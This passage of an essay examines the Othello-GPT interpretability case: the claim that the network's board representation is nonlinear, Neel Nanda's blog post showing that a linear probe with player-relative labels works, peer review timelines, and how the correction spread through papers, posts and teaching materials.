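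The weak version is well supported. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features for which researchers have found single directions in language models, often with interventions that change the model's behaviour. It calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but its strong version requires more than the survey's, including that the directions be universal and cleanly separated.

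Several counterexamples are features that models do not represent as single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that they arrange numbers on a helix. The survey also lists a GRU, an older type of recurrent network, that encodes a token's position in concentric layers, so the distance from the centre matters as well as the direction.

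A linear probe can miss that a feature has such a shape. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday has coordinate 1 along its own direction, its two neighbours have 0.62, and the other days have less. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies Monday perfectly. Seven such probes would seem to show seven separate linear features, although all seven lie in one plane and their positions encode the order of the days. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) is more favourable to the linear view, concluding that a concept such as the weekday may need several dimensions while each of its instances is still a linear feature.

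Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a small transformer that multiplies numbers. Linear directions decode each digit, but the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, arranged by whether they are odd or even and by their remainder after division by 5. Othello-GPT's squares are a milder example, with directions that work well individually and a layout that appears only when they are viewed together.

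Circles do not settle the matter, because researchers disagree about what "linear" should mean. Some mean that a feature corresponds to one direction. Others mean that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors, and that scaling a feature scales its vector. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles like the one for the months can arise when a network squeezes many one-dimensional linear features into fewer dimensions, so they need not contradict either definition. The paper also finds features that encode the value of a coordinate along a direction, and suggests that these may violate the second definition.

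*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from being able to recover them with a linear readout. When features share dimensions, interference can prevent a linear readout from recovering them even if they are stored linearly. The paper proves that a layer can nevertheless hold a number of linearly readable features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons. In Othello-GPT, the relative labels are both linearly represented and linearly readable. Disc colour differs because its components are linearly represented and readable but their product is not.

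The survey also points out that evidence of a linear representation for one feature does not justify the same claim about another, even within a single network. When a linear probe fails to find a feature, the probe may have been trained on the wrong labels, as happened with the board, or the network may represent the feature as a circle or an onion.

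## What informal work and peer review each contributed

### What fell and what stood

Li and colleagues list four contributions in their introduction: evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model, a comparison of linear and nonlinear probes, the intervention technique, and the latent saliency maps. Nanda's post corrected only the comparison of probes. It strengthened the evidence that the network represents the board, and the interventions and maps don't depend on how the network encodes the board.

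The comparison is still correct as a measurement. The paper says that nonlinear probes are superior "in this context", and they are when squares are labeled black or white and the probes cover both players' turns. The mistake was to infer from those results that the network has no simple linear representation of the board.

Li and colleagues end their paper by hoping that nonlinear probes, layerwise interventions and latent saliency maps will prove useful for models of natural language. A reader could easily have concluded that nonlinear probes are the right tool for finding a world model, but linear probes later turned out to be more accurate and easier to use for editing the model's internal board state.

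Nanda and colleagues presented their follow-up as closer to a refinement than to a correction or a relabelling, writing that their results did not contradict the earlier ones. There is a good case for calling it a refinement, because most readers cared about whether the network represented the board at all, and the follow-up strengthened the evidence that it did. An accurate linear probe removes Melanie Mitchell's objection, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, that the earlier probe might be working out the board itself.

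The paper was wrong about how the network encodes the board, so "refinement" is too mild a word for the correction. Nanda wrote that a truly nonlinear representation would have broken many of his beliefs about how a network's computation maps onto its activations and weights, and made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability. People who reverse-engineer networks would have changed their plans if they had believed the paper's claim.

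The experiment did change the labels, but calling the finding a "relabelling" makes it sound like a matter of taste. Nanda's odd-move probe kept the paper's own labels and still worked. So the post corrected one inference in the paper, and the correction strengthened the paper's main result.

### What the referees could have caught

The ICLR 2023 submission deadline was 21 September 2022, according to lecture notes from Skoltech, a university in Moscow. The reviews came out on 5 November and the decisions on 21 January 2023. Each paper got at least three reviews. An area chair then wrote a meta-review, which a senior area chair confirmed. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* lists 4,955 submissions and 1,575 acceptances (32%). Reviewers scored each paper's correctness separately from its technical and empirical novelty, so checking for errors was explicitly part of their job.

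The paper's numbers were right, but its conclusion was stronger than they supported. A careful reader could have suspected this from the text. Nanda guessed, as Olah reportedly did, that there was an underlying linear representation, and a referee with the same intuition could have asked for a weaker conclusion.

Showing that the conclusion was false required training a new probe. That took Nanda about 20 hours, using tools he had built and a version of the network he had already converted. Only 45 days passed between the submission deadline and the release of the reviews, and referees seldom run their own experiments.

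In the accepted paper, Li and colleagues report many checks, from repeated random seeds to impossible boards, but whatever the referees asked for, every check uses the same three labels. They discuss the labels only in a footnote, where they explain why they chose not to use just two (occupied and empty) but don't mention whose point of view the labels take.

Whether a conference accepts a paper depends partly on which committee reviews it. In 2021 NeurIPS, a machine learning conference like ICLR, repeated a 2014 experiment by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process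 again.

That is a good reason not to treat acceptance as proof that a paper is correct. But the experiment measured how consistently two committees judged papers, and committees can agree about a paper while both overlook the same mistake. It didn't measure how often referees catch a wrong inference, which is more relevant to Othello-GPT.

### Five months from preprint to correction

| Date | Event |
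|---|---|
| October 2022 | Li and colleagues release their preprint |
| 21 January 2023 | ICLR announces its decisions |
| 13 February 2023 | The paper's code repository announces Nanda's converted version of the network |
| March 2023 | Nanda publishes the post |
| May 2023 | ICLR meets in Kigali, Rwanda |
| September 2023 | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg release their preprint |
| December 2023 | The BlackboxNLP workshop publishes their paper |
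| June 2024 | Li and colleagues revise their preprint |

The post appeared about two months after the paper's acceptance and before the conference in Kigali. People at the talk could already have read that a linear probe worked.

This speed depended heavily on Li and colleagues. Nanda thanks Kenneth Li for releasing the weights, data and code, and writes that the project would not have been possible otherwise. The weights mattered most because they let Nanda probe the same network. If he had trained his own, as Hazineh and colleagues later did, his result might have differed from the earlier finding only because the two networks had learned different representations.

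The claim was also easy to test, because the paper specifies the probe, the labels and the error rates, and a short program can compute the correct board for any position. When Nanda's probe proved almost perfect, there was little room to dispute its success.

The original team helped too. Nanda thanks Li, Wattenberg and David Bau, three of the 2022 paper's six authors, for comments and advice. The two sides also shared code with each other. *OthelloScope*, a tool for browsing Othello-GPT's neurons, preserves a copy of the February announcement in the paper's repository that directed readers to Nanda's version. Authors don't always help people who challenge their paper, and this team could have delayed the correction by months by withholding the model's weights.

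### What the blog format allowed

The informal work was fast, though the figure of 20 hours understates how long it took. In a reply under the post, Nanda says that writing up the results took a month of spare time. That is still much faster than the formal route, which took another nine months to reach the workshop's proceedings.

The post also shows how Nanda found the new labels, which affects how much to trust them. A researcher who predicts the right labelling and then tests it has stronger evidence than one who tries dozens until a probe works. Nanda describes how neuron 1393 led him to a guess about turns, and then to a probe that worked on the first split of the data he tried. Conference papers have little room for this kind of history, and the workshop paper presents the relative labels without it, so a reader of the paper alone can't tell whether they came from a prediction or a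 search.

Other people could build on the work before any referee had seen it. The to-do list for OthelloScope includes separating "the ours, theirs, and blanks" and using the linear probe to find the positions that activate each neuron most. Hazineh and colleagues cited the post in October 2023, two months before the workshop. According to Karvonen's code repository, *chess llm interpretability*, much of its linear probing was developed with Nanda's code as a reference. That line of work led to a refereed paper.

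### What it cost

Nanda warned at the top of the post that he was confident in the main results but had probably made errors "in some of the finer details". At least one apparent slip remains. He writes that he trained his probe on layer 6 and that, in hindsight, he should have trained it on layer 6, where the board is fully computed. A commenter asked, "You mean layer 4?", which agrees with what the post says elsewhere.

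Commenters did part of a referee's work. One asked what a label on the intervention plots meant, and Nanda agreed that the notation was bad and explained it. Another questioned his statement that only legal moves matter for Othello-GPT. But a long stretch of the discussion was about whether agents trained by reinforcement learning really want to maximise reward, which has nothing to do with probes. No commenter tested the finding. The tests came later, when Andrew Lee ran the experiments for the workshop paper and the Harvard group trained its own networks.

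In those tests, Lee found that editing a single layer, as the post had done, was not enough in general, which confirmed Nanda's doubts about his interventions.

The preprint came out three months before the proceedings, so the researchers probably produced much of the better evidence while preparing the paper for a refereed venue, before any referee replied. Such venues expect baselines and a benchmark, which pushes researchers to run them. Nanda later added a note to the top of his post in which he calls the paper more rigorous "but much terser and less fun" and recommends reading both.

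Credit is another weak point of informal work. The post ends with instructions for citing it, but it is missing from the workshop preprint's reference list. Someone who traces the linear result through that paper's references will date it to September 2023, although it had been public since March.

### The record afterwards

Li and colleagues revised their preprint in June 2024, 15 months after the post and six months after the workshop proceedings. The revised paper cites nothing by Nanda, and its abstract and conclusion still describe the board representation as nonlinear, as does the abstract on the ICLR website. At least three of the authors had known about the linear result since March 2023, when they commented on the post, and Wattenberg had since co-written the paper that established it.

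A reader who downloads only the 2022 paper reads that the model represents the board nonlinearly, with no hint that this claim was later corrected. A one-line note in the June 2024 revision would have fixed that. One can defend leaving the text alone, since a conference paper records what its authors argued at the time and researchers usually correct the literature by publishing a new paper. A reader who looks up later work that cites the 2022 paper will also find the workshop paper quickly.

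Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient has a milder version of the problem. Its last dated update is from 31 January 2023. It covers only the nonlinear probes, so it is incomplete, but nothing in it became false in March.

Errors can remain in forum posts even though posts are easier to edit than papers. gjm, who wrote *Large language models learn to represent the world*, looked back at that summary for LessWrong's review of its 2023 posts and still thought the paper it summarized was important. But gjm had not followed the literature and did not know whether later work had refuted the paper or built on it, even though Nanda's correction was on the same forum. gjm also admitted that the summary contained a substantial error, the guess that the championship network was too small. The error had been corrected in the comments but not in the post, and gjm was unsure about the etiquette of editing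 such an old post.

Teaching materials show the same unevenness. *Probing* (Chowdhury and Bompilwar, 2024), a student-written page on the website of David Bau's lab, reports that linear probes had higher error rates than nonlinear ones. It links to Nanda's version of the network but leaves out his later result. The page has other errors, such as giving 2.4 million synthetic games where the paper has 20 million, so the omission may reflect a hurried reading more than anything about the field. Slides from a 2024 course at Heidelberg University teach the 2022 result and then the correction, introduced with "There is one flaw". Their source list includes the workshop paper but not the post.

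The new labels have become standard in research on Othello-GPT. The decision trees of 2025, the structured probes of 2026 and Garg's re-test all use them. Chess research is less consistent. Two of the 2026 chess studies kept white and black labels, though the choice of labels matters less in chess than in Othello.

Part of the explanation may be that interpretability research developed in two communities. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes one that came out of natural language processing and a separate "mechanistic" one that formed in parallel, and argues that the different meanings of the word "mechanistic" reflect a divide between them. The Othello result crossed that divide unusually fast, moving within a year from a forum where mechanistic researchers talk to each other to the proceedings of a workshop on interpreting language models. Nanda and colleagues were well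 placed to bring it to the other community because Wattenberg had worked on both the refereed paper and its correction. The gjm case shows that news can also fail to spread within one community.

### How far the case generalises

Nanda's post refuted a negative claim, that the board state has no simple linear form in the network. One working probe is enough to refute such a claim, so one person could do it in a weekend with little risk of being wrong. Positive claims about how a network works in general need many cases, baselines and controls, and a fast informal project is much more likely to get them wrong. The post contains both kinds of claim. Its linear probe held up, but its single-layer edit did not become a general method.

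In another case from 2023, a peer-reviewed paper challenged informally published work. In May, OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) on its website. The researchers had GPT-4 briefly describe what each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, responds to. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity, and acknowledged that most scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the same BlackboxNLP workshop as the Othello paper, tested the explanations in which the method had most confidence. Even these had high error rates, and interventions showed little or no sign that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied.

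Papers at the same refereed workshop, in the same month, confirmed one informal result and undercut another. The two results differed in how easily others could check them. A program can check whether a predicted board position is right, but nobody has a program that decides whether "words related to time" is the correct description of a neuron, so researchers needed new evaluation methods to find out how good the explanations were.

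Most questions about language models are more like the neuron case. If a linear probe for some abstract property of a text fails, there may be no obvious alternative labels to try. The right labels for Othello were fairly easy to find because the two players take turns and the rules treat them alike.

There is also a selection effect, since a weekend project that overturns a conference paper becomes well known because it worked. When a reader told Nanda that the post had made fast research look more attractive, he replied that he had tried similar experiments since, "but with much less success". He attributed this to circumstances, such as not properly setting aside the time.
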